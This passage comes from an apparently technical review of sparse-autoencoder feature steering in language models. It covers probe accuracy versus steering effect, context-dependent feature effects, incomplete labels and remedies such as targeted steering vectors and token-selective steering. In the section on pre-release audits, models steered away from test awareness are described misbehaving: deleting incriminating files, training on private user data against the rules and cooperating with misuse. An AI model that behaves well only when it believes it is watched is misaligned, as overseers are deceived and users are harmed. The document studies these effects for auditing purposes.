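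Yap compares probes for tool use and risk calibration. Both used the same SAE and predicted their labels about equally well, with R² values (the share of variation explained) of 0.792 and 0.795. Their vectors had similar lengths and were almost perpendicular. The tool-use vector led to more action, while the risk vector mainly stopped the agent from asking, without leading it to do something else instead. So a probe's accuracy didn't predict whether its vector would steer usefully. The risk vector had a large effect on asking, so Yap's description of it as "causally inert" is too strong.

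The autonomy vector's effect also depended on when it was added. Adding it only during response generation had no significant effect at strength 1 or 2. Adding it only during prompt processing increased other tool calls by d = 0.61 at strength 2, compared with 1.01 for steering throughout. Yap infers that the model decides whether to ask or act while it reads the prompt, then carries that decision forward in the recurrent layers that make up three quarters of this model. This is plausible, but Yap tested generation-only steering with just one vector and did not compare the model with an ordinary transformer. The larger effect of steering throughout also suggests that steering during generation can still contribute once the prompt has been steered.

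These results fall well short of reliable control. The study has a single author and covers one model. Yap counted tool calls but didn't check whether the agent completed its tasks, so steering could have made the agent more autonomous but less competent. Besides the missing comparison with difference-of-means vectors, Yap reports no runs with a random vector of the same size, which might also have made the agent ask less often.

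### Steering in pre-release audits

Developers have used feature steering to examine their models before release. The best-documented case is in Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025), a report on the model's safety testing. Claude Sonnet 4.5 often said it seemed to be in a test, and the researchers wanted to know whether it behaved well only because it recognised tests.

They compared an early version of the model with the final one and found four SAE features that had become more active on tests of misbehaviour, such as one for "fake or suspicious content". They added six related features and four non-SAE vectors, made by contrasting pairs of prompts such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". They steered against each of the 14 directions at every token.

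The main test used 100 scenarios that tempt the model to misbehave, for example by deleting evidence against itself. Without steering, the model mentioned being tested in more than 80% of them and misbehaved in none. Steering against any of the 14 directions made it mention tests less often. Misbehaviour stayed at zero for some directions and rose to 1–5% for others, with a maximum of 8–9%. Steering with ten random SAE features of the same length reduced mentions of testing by less and never caused misbehaviour. The older Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11% of the scenarios without any steering.

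The effect varied widely between tests. On 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, misbehaviour rose from zero to a few per cent, which is only one or a few cases. On a test of financial crime, it stayed at zero. In longer conversations, where another model played the user and tried to provoke misconduct, steering against "fake or suspicious content" increased several kinds of concerning behaviour much more than steering with random features did. In one of these conversations, the model trained a system on private user data while acknowledging that this broke the rules.

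Anthropic points out several reasons for caution. The researchers tuned the strengths by hand, needed a weaker setting for the longer conversations, and excluded garbled responses. In one example, the steered model deleted incriminating files without reasoning about it first, so steering may simply have made it think less carefully. The features' natural activations only weakly predicted which responses would be misaligned. The experiment also can't show whether SAE features work better than the other vectors, because the SAE features all had the same length and the other vectors did not.

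An audit may only need to show that features can influence behaviour. The researchers wanted to know whether the model's recognition of tests could be suppressing misbehaviour, and they found good evidence that it could, because a few features raised misbehaviour above zero when random ones didn't. A developer who wanted to use the same features to make the model behave well would need to predict their effects, which ranged from nothing to 9% on a single test.

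*An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* describes a similar experiment on Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, in which suppressing directions linked to awareness of testing again increased misaligned behaviour, especially cooperation with misuse. This supports steering as an audit method, but not necessarily steering with SAE features, since such directions can also come from contrasting prompts. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a third-party summary of the same system card, Anthropic also used features to monitor training, by flagging transcripts in which a feature was unusually active. This monitoring requires a feature to detect a behaviour, but not to control it.

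## Why does success on a narrow task predict so little?

Differences in measurement explain part of the gap between steering results on narrow tasks and on broader behaviours. The rest has to do with the features and how researchers choose them. A feature's effect can change with context, its activations may not show what steering it will do, its label can miss some of its effects, and a behaviour may not correspond to any small set of features. These problems can occur together, but they can undermine different kinds of transfer, and the evidence is better for some than for others.

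### Does a feature have the same effect in every context?

Ablating a feature always moves the residual stream along the same line, the feature's decoder direction. Later layers process this change together with the rest of the stream, so its effect on the output can differ between prompts. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) measured this variation in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, using a method they call Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis.

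The method takes one feature and between 8 and 64 contexts in which it is active. In each context, the researchers run the model from the SAE's reconstruction, once with the feature and once without it, and record how every logit changes:

Δ = logits without the feature − logits with the feature

Because both runs use the reconstruction, they differ only in the feature. The researchers then calculate the cosine similarity between the changes from each pair of contexts and take the average:

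C = average of cos(Δₐ, Δ_b) over all pairs of different contexts a and b

If C is 1, removing the feature pushes the logits in the same direction every time, though not necessarily by the same amount. If C is near 0, the directions have little in common on average. The researchers describe a feature as having one consistent direction only if its C is at least 0.80.

Suppose a feature helps the model copy a word from earlier in the prompt, and that removing the feature lowers that word's logit by 2 and raises the logit of "the" by 1.

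| Word to be copied | Change for "apple" | Change for "car" | Change for "lamp" | Change for "the" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| apple | −2 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| car | 0 | −2 | 0 | +1 |
| lamp | 0 | 0 | −2 | +1 |

The squared length of each row is 5, and the dot product of any two rows is 1, so every cosine is 1/5 and C is 0.2, far below 0.80, even though the feature has exactly the same function in all three contexts. A feature that only ever supported the word "France" would have a C of 1.

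Hoang and colleagues applied this method to three SAEs for one layer of Gemma 2 2B, each with about 65,000 features. To find features tied to facts, they used the RAVEL mask for changing a city's country. To find features tied to operations on the prompt, they used four tasks set by the prompt. The model had to copy the word that followed a random sequence, give the label that the prompt assigned to certain words, complete rules about invented categories ("Every storpist is a stopin") or translate single words. They kept features that were active on at least 90% of the examples in a task.

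| Features tied to | Features tested | One consistent direction | Another simple pattern | Diffuse effects | No pattern assigned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations on the prompt | 239 | 3 | 3 | 74 | 159 |
| Facts | 10,632 | 25 | 2,058 | 2,589 | 5,960 |

Consistent directions are very rare in both groups. The groups differ more in looser patterns, such as effects that vary within a small number of directions. About a fifth of the features tied to facts show one of these looser patterns, compared with about 1% of those tied to operations. Some of the 239 features are repeats, because a feature is counted once for each task it appears in. The 239 also include 57 from the translation task, which depends on the model's own knowledge of words as well as the prompt.

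This result is limited to one layer of one fairly small model. More than half of the features in each group fit none of the patterns, and Hoang and colleagues warn against extending their conclusions to them. The group of features tied to facts is also very broad. In one SAE, the mask selected 12,900 features, a fifth of the total, and many of them probably have little to do with countries. That SAE supplied most of the features tested but only 5 of the 25 with a consistent direction. The share was higher in another SAE, but still only 1.2% (14 of 1,167 features).

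The copying example suggests a more basic objection, that features with scattered effects on the logits can still serve one purpose reliably. The researchers' own ablations support this. In one SAE, removing the nine features selected for the labelling task reduced accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine other features with similar activity left it at 93.6% on average. Across all the tasks and SAEs, removing the selected features lowered accuracy by 4 to 82 percentage points. These features matter as a group, even though hardly any of them push the output in a fixed direction.

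The finding therefore casts doubt on even the most modest kind of transfer, where steering has the same effect across the prompts of one task, if the intended effect is to promote particular words. It is weaker evidence about behaviours, because a good feature for deference should promote different words in a conversation about tax than in one about diets. Hoang and colleagues also removed features at their natural values, whereas very strong amplification may produce more uniform effects by overriding the context, as it seems to have done with the Golden Gate Bridge feature.

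Context dependence also helps explain why narrow tests look encouraging. A fixed prompt format holds constant much of the context that could change a feature's effect. Steering with a feature may therefore work on a thousand test prompts that differ only in a name, but may still fail when the wording, topic or position in the conversation changes.

### Can activations show what an intervention will do?

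Researchers often choose features by comparing their activations with the behaviour they want to control. For instance, they may look for features that are more active when the model answers correctly. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* asks whether such evidence can determine what happens when someone edits the feature. It defines the effect of an intervention as

α = average over prompts of δ(x) · ∇F(x)

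Here x is the model's activations on a prompt, δ(x) is the change the intervention makes to them, and F(x) is the model's output, such as the log-probability of the right answer. The gradient ∇F(x) gives the slope of the output in every direction, so its dot product with δ(x) estimates how much the intervention changes the output. The paper calls the average of this dot product the intervention attribution.

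Someone who only observes the model has pairs of activations and outputs, without the slopes. The paper proves that these pairs generally don't determine α if the average edit moves the activations in a direction in which they never vary across the prompts. A small example shows why. Suppose the activations have two coordinates and there are two prompts, one at (0, 0) with an output of 0 and one at (1, 0) with an output of 1. At least three models fit these observations:

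| Possible model | Output at (0, 0) | Output at (1, 0) | Effect of adding 1 to the second coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| F = x₁ | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| F = x₁ + 5x₂ | 0 | 1 | +5 |
| F = x₁ − 5x₂ | 0 | 1 | −5 |

Every correlation, significance test or probe based on these two prompts gives the same result for all three models. But steering along the second coordinate has no effect in one model, helps in another and does harm in the third, so we cannot infer the size or sign of the effect from these observations.

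In the paper's experiments, nearly all of a typical steering edit lay outside the directions in which the observed activations varied. This is partly because the researchers compared prompts only within groups that had the same task, answer and length. Each group in the evaluation data had at most eleven prompts, so its activations could vary in at most ten directions. With a large and varied enough set of prompts, the activations might vary in every direction, and the proof would no longer apply.

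Some problems would remain even with more data. Suppose two features are always active together, but the model uses only the second to choose its answer. The first feature's activation predicts the answer perfectly, but steering it does not change the answer. This kind of confounding is one of three terms in the paper's exact formula for the gap between a linear probe's prediction and the attribution. Another term arises when the output depends nonlinearly on the activations, because the probe fits a single slope across all prompts while the model's slope varies between prompts.

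The remaining term matters for ablation, where the size of the edit depends on how active the feature is. Suppose a feature has an activation of 4 on a prompt where the slope is 0, and 0 on a prompt where the slope is 4. The average activation and average slope are both 2, and multiplying them gives an estimated effect of size 4. But ablating the feature does nothing on either prompt, because the feature is active only where the output doesn't depend on it.

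The researchers tested how much this matters in four models, on eleven tasks including capital cities, antonyms, arithmetic and the indirect object task. They compared predictions from gradients with predictions from a linear probe that read the activations at the prompt's last token. They checked whether each method correctly predicted the sign of the effect of ablating a single feature, and whether it ranked first the feature that had the largest effect when steered by its highest observed activation.

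| Model | Right sign: gradients | Right sign: probe | Best feature ranked first: attribution | Best feature ranked first: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 92% | 21% | 4 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 91% | 22% | 4 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 93% | 17% | 4 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97% | 35% | 4 of 4 | 1 of 4 |

The paper counts a prediction of zero as a sign error, and the probe predicts zero for any feature that is active only before the last token. The probe's low scores for sign therefore don't mean that its predictions usually point the wrong way. In GPT-2 and the two Gemma models, about a third of the selected features had a noticeable estimated effect where the probe predicted almost none. Probes that averaged over all positions avoided most of this problem but still overstated the effects.

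The probe coefficients were also much larger than the effects of steering. For the features with the largest coefficients, the typical coefficient was more than 100 times the effect of steering the feature by a small amount.

The top-ranked feature can have less effect than one ranked much lower. In one example, Gemma 2 9B assigned "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the continuation of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". An activation-based method selected 39 features for this task. Ablating the top-ranked feature hardly changed the probability, but ablating the one ranked 23rd, an edit only a quarter as large, raised it to 0.403. The researchers picked this example after seeing their overall results, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

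These results mainly cast doubt on whether methods for selecting features transfer. They help explain why choosing features by how well they detect a concept did not improve steering on AxBench, and why two of Yap's equally accurate probes produced vectors with such different effects on an agent. Activation is still somewhat useful for finding candidate features, since researchers used it to find the unknown-entity feature and the persona features in GPT-4o.

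Anyone with access to the model's weights can also get the missing information with little compute, because one backward pass per prompt gives the gradient. OpenAI's slope-based search for misalignment features suggests that the gradient can help with behaviours too.

Gradients estimate the effects of small changes, but steering a behaviour often requires large ones. When the researchers steered features by their highest observed activation, the gradient estimate had the right sign for nearly all of them. At five times that size, the actual effect differed from the estimate by more than half for most features. Gradients also require a single number to differentiate. For a factual question, this can be the log-probability of the answer. For a behaviour, researchers have to choose an example response, and the ranking of features may depend on its wording.

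### What if a label describes only some of a feature's effects?

To check a feature's label, researchers usually steer with it at one strength and see whether the text changes as expected. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen argue that this can hide the feature's other effects. Their main example is a feature in a small Qwen model that is most active when the model outputs statements that it is an AI without personal feelings. They labelled it "AI self-disclaimer" and asked the model each of eight questions about itself, such as "Are you sentient?", 12 times at every steering strength.

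| Steering strength | −1000 | −500 | 0 | 500 | 1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responses with a disclaimer | 3% | 73% | 88% | 34% | 0% |

Disclaimers became less common whether the feature was strengthened or weakened. If the label described the feature's effect, strengthening it should not have reduced them. At a strength of 500, the model often wrote in the style of a philosopher, describing itself as "deep in contemplation and introspection". But these are the repetitive texts that the usual automatic checks missed, so most of the evidence for a second style comes from partly broken text.

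Steering with a similar feature in Gemma 2 2B produced much more fluent text. When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen subtracted the feature at a strength of 200, the share of responses written mainly as "we" rose from 6% to 100%, while the share with a disclaimer fell from 97% to 61%. The steered text was about as varied as normal text. They consider this the clean case of a feature switching to a second effect.

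But if the label is right, subtracting the feature should produce fewer disclaimers. Every response used "we", including the 61% with a disclaimer, so the new voice did not simply replace the old one. This case is good evidence that the feature has an effect its label doesn't describe, but it doesn't contradict the label. It is also based on only 36 responses to three prompts at each strength.

Other features behaved more simply. Raising the strength of a feature for humans creating art from −1000 to 500 steadily increased the share of texts with philosophical vocabulary from 0% to 99%, though the share fell slightly at 1000. A feature for metaphysical questions seemed to reverse its effect at high strength, but 89% of the texts at that strength were word loops or nonsense. An automatic search through 50 Qwen features flagged one possible switch, which the researchers rejected after reading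 the texts.

Qwen's text had already become repetitive at the strengths needed to change its style, and the search rule would have missed even the original example, so this search doesn't show that such switches are rare. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen don't estimate how often labels fail in this way.

Anthropic's "gender bias awareness" feature is a more worrying case, because even moderate strengthening raised Claude's bias scores. Incomplete labels are mainly a problem for transfer across tasks, because a user may not notice an effect the label leaves out until the feature is used in a setting where that effect matters.

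If unclear features were the main obstacle, SAEs whose features are easier to describe should steer better. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, tested this with 90 SAEs, covering three models, five designs and six levels of sparsity. For the interpretability score, a language model described each feature and then predicted which new texts would activate it. The steering score was the one from AxBench. To compare the two, they used Kendall's rank correlation, which, without ties, is

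τ = (pairs of SAEs that both scores rank the same way − pairs they rank in opposite ways) / all pairs

The correlation between interpretability and steering score was 0.298, meaning that the more interpretable SAE also steered better in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The researchers then restricted the steering test to features that, when amplified, greatly changed the probability of the model's most likely next token. This raised the smaller Gemma model's average steering score from 0.133 to 0.328. But across all 90 SAEs, the correlation with interpretability fell to 0.08, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

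The first correlation may even be too high. AxBench's judge looks for the concept named in a feature's description, so an inaccurate description can lower both scores. The second correlation may be too low, because Wang and colleagues tried several groups of features for each SAE and kept the one that steered best, which makes the steering scores depend partly on luck. One common design, TopK, still had a correlation of 0.47 after this selection. That could be a real exception, but it is the highest of 14 subgroup results, and at least one of these could easily be high by chance.

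The study compares whole SAEs, so it doesn't show whether the most interpretable features within one SAE steer better than the others. Its interpretability score measures only how well a description predicts when a feature is active. The results suggest that better descriptions of when features are active would improve steering little, but descriptions of how features affect the model's output could still help.

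Labels can't be the whole explanation. O'Brien and colleagues chose their refusal feature by its effect rather than its label, and steering with it still made the model much worse at mathematics. We can know that a feature has the intended effect without knowing what else it will change.

### Can researchers break a behaviour down into features?

Steering a single feature for plural nouns can be enough to change a verb's form, but there may be no single feature for corrigibility, a model's willingness to let people correct or modify it. One way to look for the right features is to take a steering vector that already influences the behaviour and pass it through the SAE's encoder. *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* (Mayne, Yang and Mahdi, 2024) showed that this gives misleading results.

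In one study, researchers built a difference-of-means vector for the chat version of Gemma 2 2B from 290 multiple-choice questions about changes to how the model works, each with one answer that accepted the change and one that did not. They then compared the sparse autoencoder features for this vector with those for a zero vector, which contains no information.

| Rank | Corrigibility vector: feature | Activation | Zero vector: feature | Activation |
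|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4888 | 95.0 | 4888 | 89.1 |
| 2 | 15603 | 36.3 | 15603 | 35.9 |
| 3 | 12695 | 22.6 | 7589 | 19.8 |
| 4 | 7589 | 18.9 | 15471 | 11.8 |
| 5 | 2350 | 11.4 | 2350 | 10.7 |

The two lists are nearly the same, so the SAE's output has very little to do with corrigibility. The same two features also came first for six other behaviours, including sycophancy and refusal.

The cause is the encoder, z = σ(Ex + b). Training fits the offset b to ordinary activations, which share a large component whatever the text is about. For feature 4888, this component makes Ex strongly negative, and a large positive b cancels it, so the feature is normally close to zero. A difference-of-means vector lacks this component because subtracting one average from another removes what they share. The offset then has nothing to cancel, so it activates the feature by itself.

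The vector is also much shorter than ordinary activations, which makes the offset even more dominant. Lengthening the vector doesn't solve the problem, because it can't restore the component that the subtraction removed, so the vector remains unlike the activations the SAE was trained on.

The encoder also can't represent negative amounts of a feature. If the SAE reconstructed the activations for both kinds of answer perfectly, the steering vector would be

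v = (z₁⁺ − z₁⁻)d₁ + (z₂⁺ − z₂⁻)d₂ + …

where zᵢ⁺ is a feature's average activation on answers that show the behaviour and zᵢ⁻ is its average on answers that don't. Any feature that is more active on the second kind of answer has a negative coefficient, but σ turns negative values into zero. Mayne and colleagues looked at the 100 features with the largest differences for each behaviour and found that between 44 and 58 of them had negative coefficients.

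When an SAE leaves out a negative coefficient, it can also wrongly include a different feature with a positive one. Feature 14004 was much more active on answers that rejected correction, so it should have a negative coefficient in the corrigibility vector. Its direction is nearly opposite to that of feature 3517 (cosine similarity −0.82), so subtracting feature 14004 is much like adding feature 3517. The SAE's decomposition of the vector therefore included feature 3517, even though that feature was rarely active on either kind of answer.

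This could stop steering that works on a short answer from working on a broad behaviour. Strengthening the features at the top of such a list would mostly amplify artefacts of the encoder. Even a feature that really contributes to the behaviour might have little effect alone if the behaviour also depends on suppressing many other features.

The evidence that negative coefficients matter is less complete than the evidence about the offset. About half of the 100 coefficients would also be negative if the differences were random noise, and Mayne and colleagues did not test these features' effects by steering with them. OpenAI's later work on emergent misalignment is better evidence, because strengthening a feature that harmful training had suppressed restored good behaviour.

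That work also suggests that behaviours are sometimes easier to break down than the corrigibility results imply. Mayne and colleagues propose running the SAE separately on the activations for each answer, then subtracting one set of feature activations from the other. The encoder then receives only ordinary activations, and the differences can be negative, although the SAE's reconstruction error enters twice. They did not test this, but the researchers who found the persona features in GPT-4o used a similar comparison.

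Another option is to skip the encoder and search for a combination of decoder directions that adds up to the vector. This avoids the offset, but still leaves a choice between subtracting one feature and adding another that points in nearly the opposite direction. In Phi-3 Mini, approximating steering vectors with a few features worked for refusal but not for sycophancy. It may be that only some behaviours can be described with a few features, or the available SAEs may lack the features needed to describe sycophancy.

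Mayne and colleagues also raise the possibility that the correct description of a steering vector depends on the text. A vector may weaken a feature that is active in one text. In a text where the opposite feature is active, the same vector may strengthen that opposite feature, with a different effect on what the model writes. They leave this to future research. If they are right, a list of features that accurately describes a vector on multiple-choice questions could misdescribe its effect in a long conversation.

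## Which remedies make steering carry further?

Output scores, better labels and gradient-based estimates can help researchers choose a better feature from an existing SAE. Other remedies change how researchers build the steering vector, train the SAE or time the intervention, and some aim to predict side effects. Whether there is good evidence that a remedy improves transfer depends on how it was tested. A method tuned and tested on one task may fail on another, and even one that works on two tasks may need different features for each.

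### Building a vector from its measured effects

As with the feature for "primary", adding a feature's decoder direction doesn't always bring its concept into the text. Chalnev, Siu and Conmy (2024), in *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features*, found a feature in Gemma 2 2B that is active on months in dates like "1st of January". Steering with it made the model write the digits of years, which usually come next. Their method, SAE-Targeted Steering, therefore starts with the feature that should be active on the output, then looks for a vector that produces text that activates it.

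To measure a vector's effects, they let the model write with and without it, run both sets of texts through the SAE, and subtract one set of average activations from the other. The result, y, has one number per feature. After repeating this for 50,000 vectors, they fit a linear formula:

y ≈ vM + b

Here v is a steering vector of length 1, M is a matrix with one column per feature, and b is the change that tends to occur whatever the vector. To target feature j, they use

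v = mⱼ / ‖mⱼ‖ − Mb / ‖Mb‖

and rescale the result to length 1. Column j of M, written mⱼ, is the direction with the largest predicted effect on the target feature. Mb is the direction that most promotes the changes that come with steering in general, so subtracting it should reduce them.

This formula allows other features to change along with the target. Chalnev and colleagues also used the pseudoinverse of M to solve for a vector that changes only the target, but its average score was 0.12, compared with 0.36 for the simpler formula. They suggest that the simpler formula benefits from how they collected the data. They scaled each of the 50,000 vectors to make the model's predictions worse by the same amount, so vectors with broad side effects got a lower strength and showed a smaller effect on any one feature. As a result, these vectors already count for less in M.

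Tests of the method covered nine topics. In each test, a base model continued the words "I think" for 32 tokens. GPT-4o-mini rated each text on how well it fit the topic and how coherent it was. The score is the product of the two average ratings, each between 0 and 1.

| Topic and model | Difference-of-means vector | SAE feature's own direction | SAE-Targeted Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| London, Gemma 2 2B | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.54 |
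| Weddings, Gemma 2 2B | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.54 |
| Christianity, Gemma 2 2B | 0.35 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| Average of nine topics, Gemma 2 2B | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.36 |
| Average of nine topics, Gemma 2 9B | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.34 |

The choice of direction can matter a lot: the SAE clearly had a feature for London, but adding that feature's decoder direction achieved almost nothing. The advantage was smaller in the larger model, where the difference-of-means vector did better on four topics.

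All these scores use the steering strength that worked best on the test texts, which inflates the scores of every method, and the study has no prompting baseline. Results were similar when the texts began with "Surprisingly,", but that is another neutral opening, so it is little evidence of how the methods would perform on instructions or conversations. Some of the gain may also come from how the judge rated coherence. Subtracting Mb raised the coherence rating above that of unsteered text, but Chalnev and colleagues noticed that it also filled the text with proper nouns, which the judge may have mistaken for better writing.

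### Adding neighbours and weighting features by information

Steering a behaviour usually takes more than one feature, and SAEs often split a single concept among several. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* shows that the usual method, ranking features by how well their activations match a task, can miss better sets. The researchers replaced the lower half of the top 100 features with random picks from ranks 50 to 150, and some of the 32 resulting sets steered better than the original 100.

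Their remedy keeps the highest-ranked features and fills the remaining places with features that have similar decoder directions. The weight of each added feature depends on how similar it is to the closest original feature. They tested this on one fairly narrow task, answering questions from a passage that contradicts what the model learned in training, and on two broader ones, writing more positively and avoiding toxic language.

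Adding neighbouring features improved the main score in all 24 combinations of task, model and ranking method for Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2 2B, but the median gain was only about 1.2 points on a scale of 100. The researchers chose the number of features using earlier results on the same tasks, and did not compare the method with prompting. The toxicity score is also flawed, because gibberish counts as non-toxic. One ranking method did unusually well on it in Llama 2 when it used many features, because the model had stopped producing meaningful text.

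Morise (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, chooses and weights features by how well they distinguish the desired kind of text from other text. If a feature is active in a share p of one collection and a share q of the other, the information it provides is

J = H((p + q)/2) − ½H(p) − ½H(q), where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

J is 0 for a feature that is active half the time in both collections, and 1 bit for a feature that is always active in one and never in the other. The sum of J over all features measures how different the two collections are. Morise builds the steering vector one feature at a time, each time adding the feature that should bring the model's activations closest to those for the desired text. Unlike ranking features separately, this accounts for overlap between them. Morise also rejects features that would push the activations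 too far from those for general text.

In the main test, a model wrote questions about given topics, and steering was used to control which of seven kinds of question it wrote, such as one about causes or evidence. In the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, steering at layer 31 produced the intended kind 95% of the time on average, compared with 88% for a simpler SAE method and 82% for a prompt. Much of this gap comes from questions about the scope of a claim, where the prompt worked only 26% of the time. Without those questions, the averages are 95% for steering at layer 31, 93% for the simpler method and 91% for the prompt. Morise also reports results at the steering strength that worked best on the test topics for each kind of question, while the prompt had no comparable setting to tune.

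Morise then applied a simplified version of the method to safety. With ten features, it raised Llama 3.1 8B's average harmlessness rating on jailbreak prompts from 4.47 to 4.86 out of 5, without making the text less fluent. Six of the ten features had no direct connection to safety and were active on phrases like "It's important" or "Thank you for sharing", so someone choosing features by label would probably have left them out. The model may also have become less willing to answer harmless questions, which this evaluation did not test.

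### Predicting trouble before steering

Predicting which features will cause side effects could help researchers avoid much of the trial and error. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* examined 300 features in each of four models and measured two side effects. One is inconsistency, when steering with a feature changes the logits in different directions in different contexts. The study measures consistency as the average cosine similarity, ignoring its sign, between the feature's effect in each context and its average effect. The other is disturbance, the number of later features that change noticeably, divided by the size of the effect on the logits.

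The predictions use statistics that require no steering, such as how similar a feature's decoder direction is to those of other features and how directly the feature affects the logits. The study trained a linear model on some of the features to predict steering problems from these statistics. The model then ranked the remaining features, and the study tested the most and least promising ones by steering with them on new text.

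| Model | Consistency: predicted clean | Consistency: predicted messy | Disturbance: predicted clean | Disturbance: predicted messy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.61 | 0.54 | 3.49 | 4.01 |
| Pythia-70m | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.28 |

The screening significantly improved both measures only in GPT-2. It improved consistency in Pythia and reduced disturbance in Gemma and Llama, though the reduction in Gemma was tiny. In these two larger models, even the features predicted to be clean had a consistency of only about 0.2. Screening therefore does little to reduce the context dependence that Hoang and colleagues found.

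The most useful statistic also differed between models. In GPT-2, it was how crowded the space around a decoder direction was, while in Gemma it was the length of the feature's encoder weights. The general procedure carries over to new models, but users would first have to steer with a sample of features in the new model to learn which statistics matter. The study also steered at a single low strength, on encyclopaedia text, with no target behaviour, so a feature that passes the screening may still be useless for the behaviour someone wants.

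Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, tried to predict the lowest steering strength at which a feature would raise a model's refusal rate by 10 percentage points on 100 safety-related prompts. In the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, features with more crowded decoder directions needed less strength, with a rank correlation of −0.55 at layer 20. The strongest correlation in Llama 3.1 8B was −0.27, and in Qwen3 8B there was almost none among the features that worked. Even in Gemma, crowding helped rank features by the strength they needed but didn't predict the strength itself, so a user would still have to tune each one.

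Crowded features, which have many neighbours with similar directions, are probably easier to steer because steering along one direction also pushes the model along similar ones. The neighbours of easily steered features were 3.4 times as aligned with the average refusal direction as the neighbours of other features. This may also make crowded features riskier, since in GPT-2 they disturbed more of the later features. Choosing features that need little steering strength could therefore mean choosing those with more side effects. Khan and colleagues did not measure side effects, and call this the most important open question for turning their results into safety guidance.

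### Training the SAE differently

Reconstruction alone doesn't determine which features an SAE learns. When Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, trained SAEs on Pythia-70m from three random starting points, fewer than 2% of the features matched across all three. They then added a penalty on the size of the SAE's weights:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(‖E‖² + ‖D‖²)

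Every decoder direction also had a fixed length, so in practice the penalty affected only the encoder. Among the features that survived training, the share that matched rose to about 35%.

Steering success rose from 6.3% with the ordinary SAE to 13.0% with the regularised one. A trial counted as a success if GPT-5.1 judged that steering had changed how the text related to the feature's description. These rates cover only features with a valid description, which all 300 features sampled from the ordinary SAE had, but only 185 of the 300 from the regularised SAE. If the other 115 counted as failures, the regularised SAE's success rate would be 8.0%, not much better than 6.3%. The regularisation penalty also left only about 1,700 of the 16,384 features working.

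Jedryszek and Crook suspect that a smaller SAE without the penalty would do about as well, but they did not test one. They chose the steering settings that worked best on the same SAEs and had no prompting baseline. The study therefore suggests a way to get more reproducible features, but is weak evidence that these features control behaviour any better.

Kaneko and colleagues instead change what the features are trained to predict. In Sparse-to-Sparse learning, the last layer's features are trained to reproduce the model's output. Training then works backwards through the model, with each earlier layer's features trained to predict those of the layer after it. Unlike ordinary SAE training, this favours features with predictable effects in later layers.

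Sparse-to-Sparse learning was tested on a narrow task and a broader one. In the narrow task, models had to choose the true answer to multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. In the broader task, models wrote 50 tokens of free text, and a classifier rated how positive it was. When methods were compared at the same total change in output, Sparse-to-Sparse learning did best in 15 of 16 combinations of model and task.

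In GPT-2 Medium, the improvement in truthfulness was 67% larger than with an ordinary SAE, and the shift in sentiment was 34% larger. Compared with end-to-end SAEs, which also learn from the model's output, the advantage was only 14% for truthfulness and 9% for sentiment. Most of the benefit may therefore come from training features on how they affect the model's output, rather than from this particular method.

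This is one of the best-controlled comparisons in this area, with separate data for selecting features, tuning strengths and testing. But the researchers built a new steering vector for each task, so they did not test whether features for truthfulness would help with anything else. They also did not compare steering with prompting. The gains they report do not count the damage from replacing the model's activations with sparse features at every layer, so the practical benefit could be smaller.

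### Choosing when to steer

Steering at every token can do unnecessary damage, as it did in the tense experiments, because many tokens already fit the target or are unrelated to it. In *Right Token, Right Time*, Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026) steer only a fixed share of tokens and study which ones to choose.

They build a vector from the SAE features that are most active on examples of the behaviour, and measure how well the model's activations align with it at each token. Their simpler method steers the tokens with the lowest alignment. The more advanced one also takes recent tokens into account:

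e = target alignment − current alignment

ē = (1 − β) × previous ē + β × e

probability of steering = p₀ + κ₁e + κ₂ē

Here e is the current shortfall and ē is a running average of recent shortfalls. The researchers set p₀ so that the method steers the permitted share of tokens, and κ₁ and κ₂ determine how strongly the method responds to shortfalls. The researchers limit the probability to between 0 and 1.

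For example, suppose p₀ is 0.2, κ₁ is 0.1, κ₂ is 0.2 and β is 0.25. If the alignment falls 1 unit short on a single token, ē rises from 0 to 0.25 and the probability of steering is 0.35. If the shortfall lasts four tokens, ē reaches 0.68 and the probability rises to 0.44. A text that keeps drifting from the target is therefore more likely to be steered than one with a single unusual word.

Feedback like this could make a model swing between too much and too little steering. Eshraghi and colleagues prove that the steering settles down for a certain range of settings if steering a token shifts the next token's alignment by a fixed amount on average. The proof covers only this simplified description of how a language model behaves.

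In tests on two base models and three target behaviours, the two methods changed behaviour more than other ways of choosing the same number of tokens to steer, and did the least harm to fluency. Taking recent tokens into account helped most when only a few tokens could be steered. When steering away from toxic language, only these two methods produced responses that both judges preferred to unsteered ones for following instructions, whatever share of tokens was steered.

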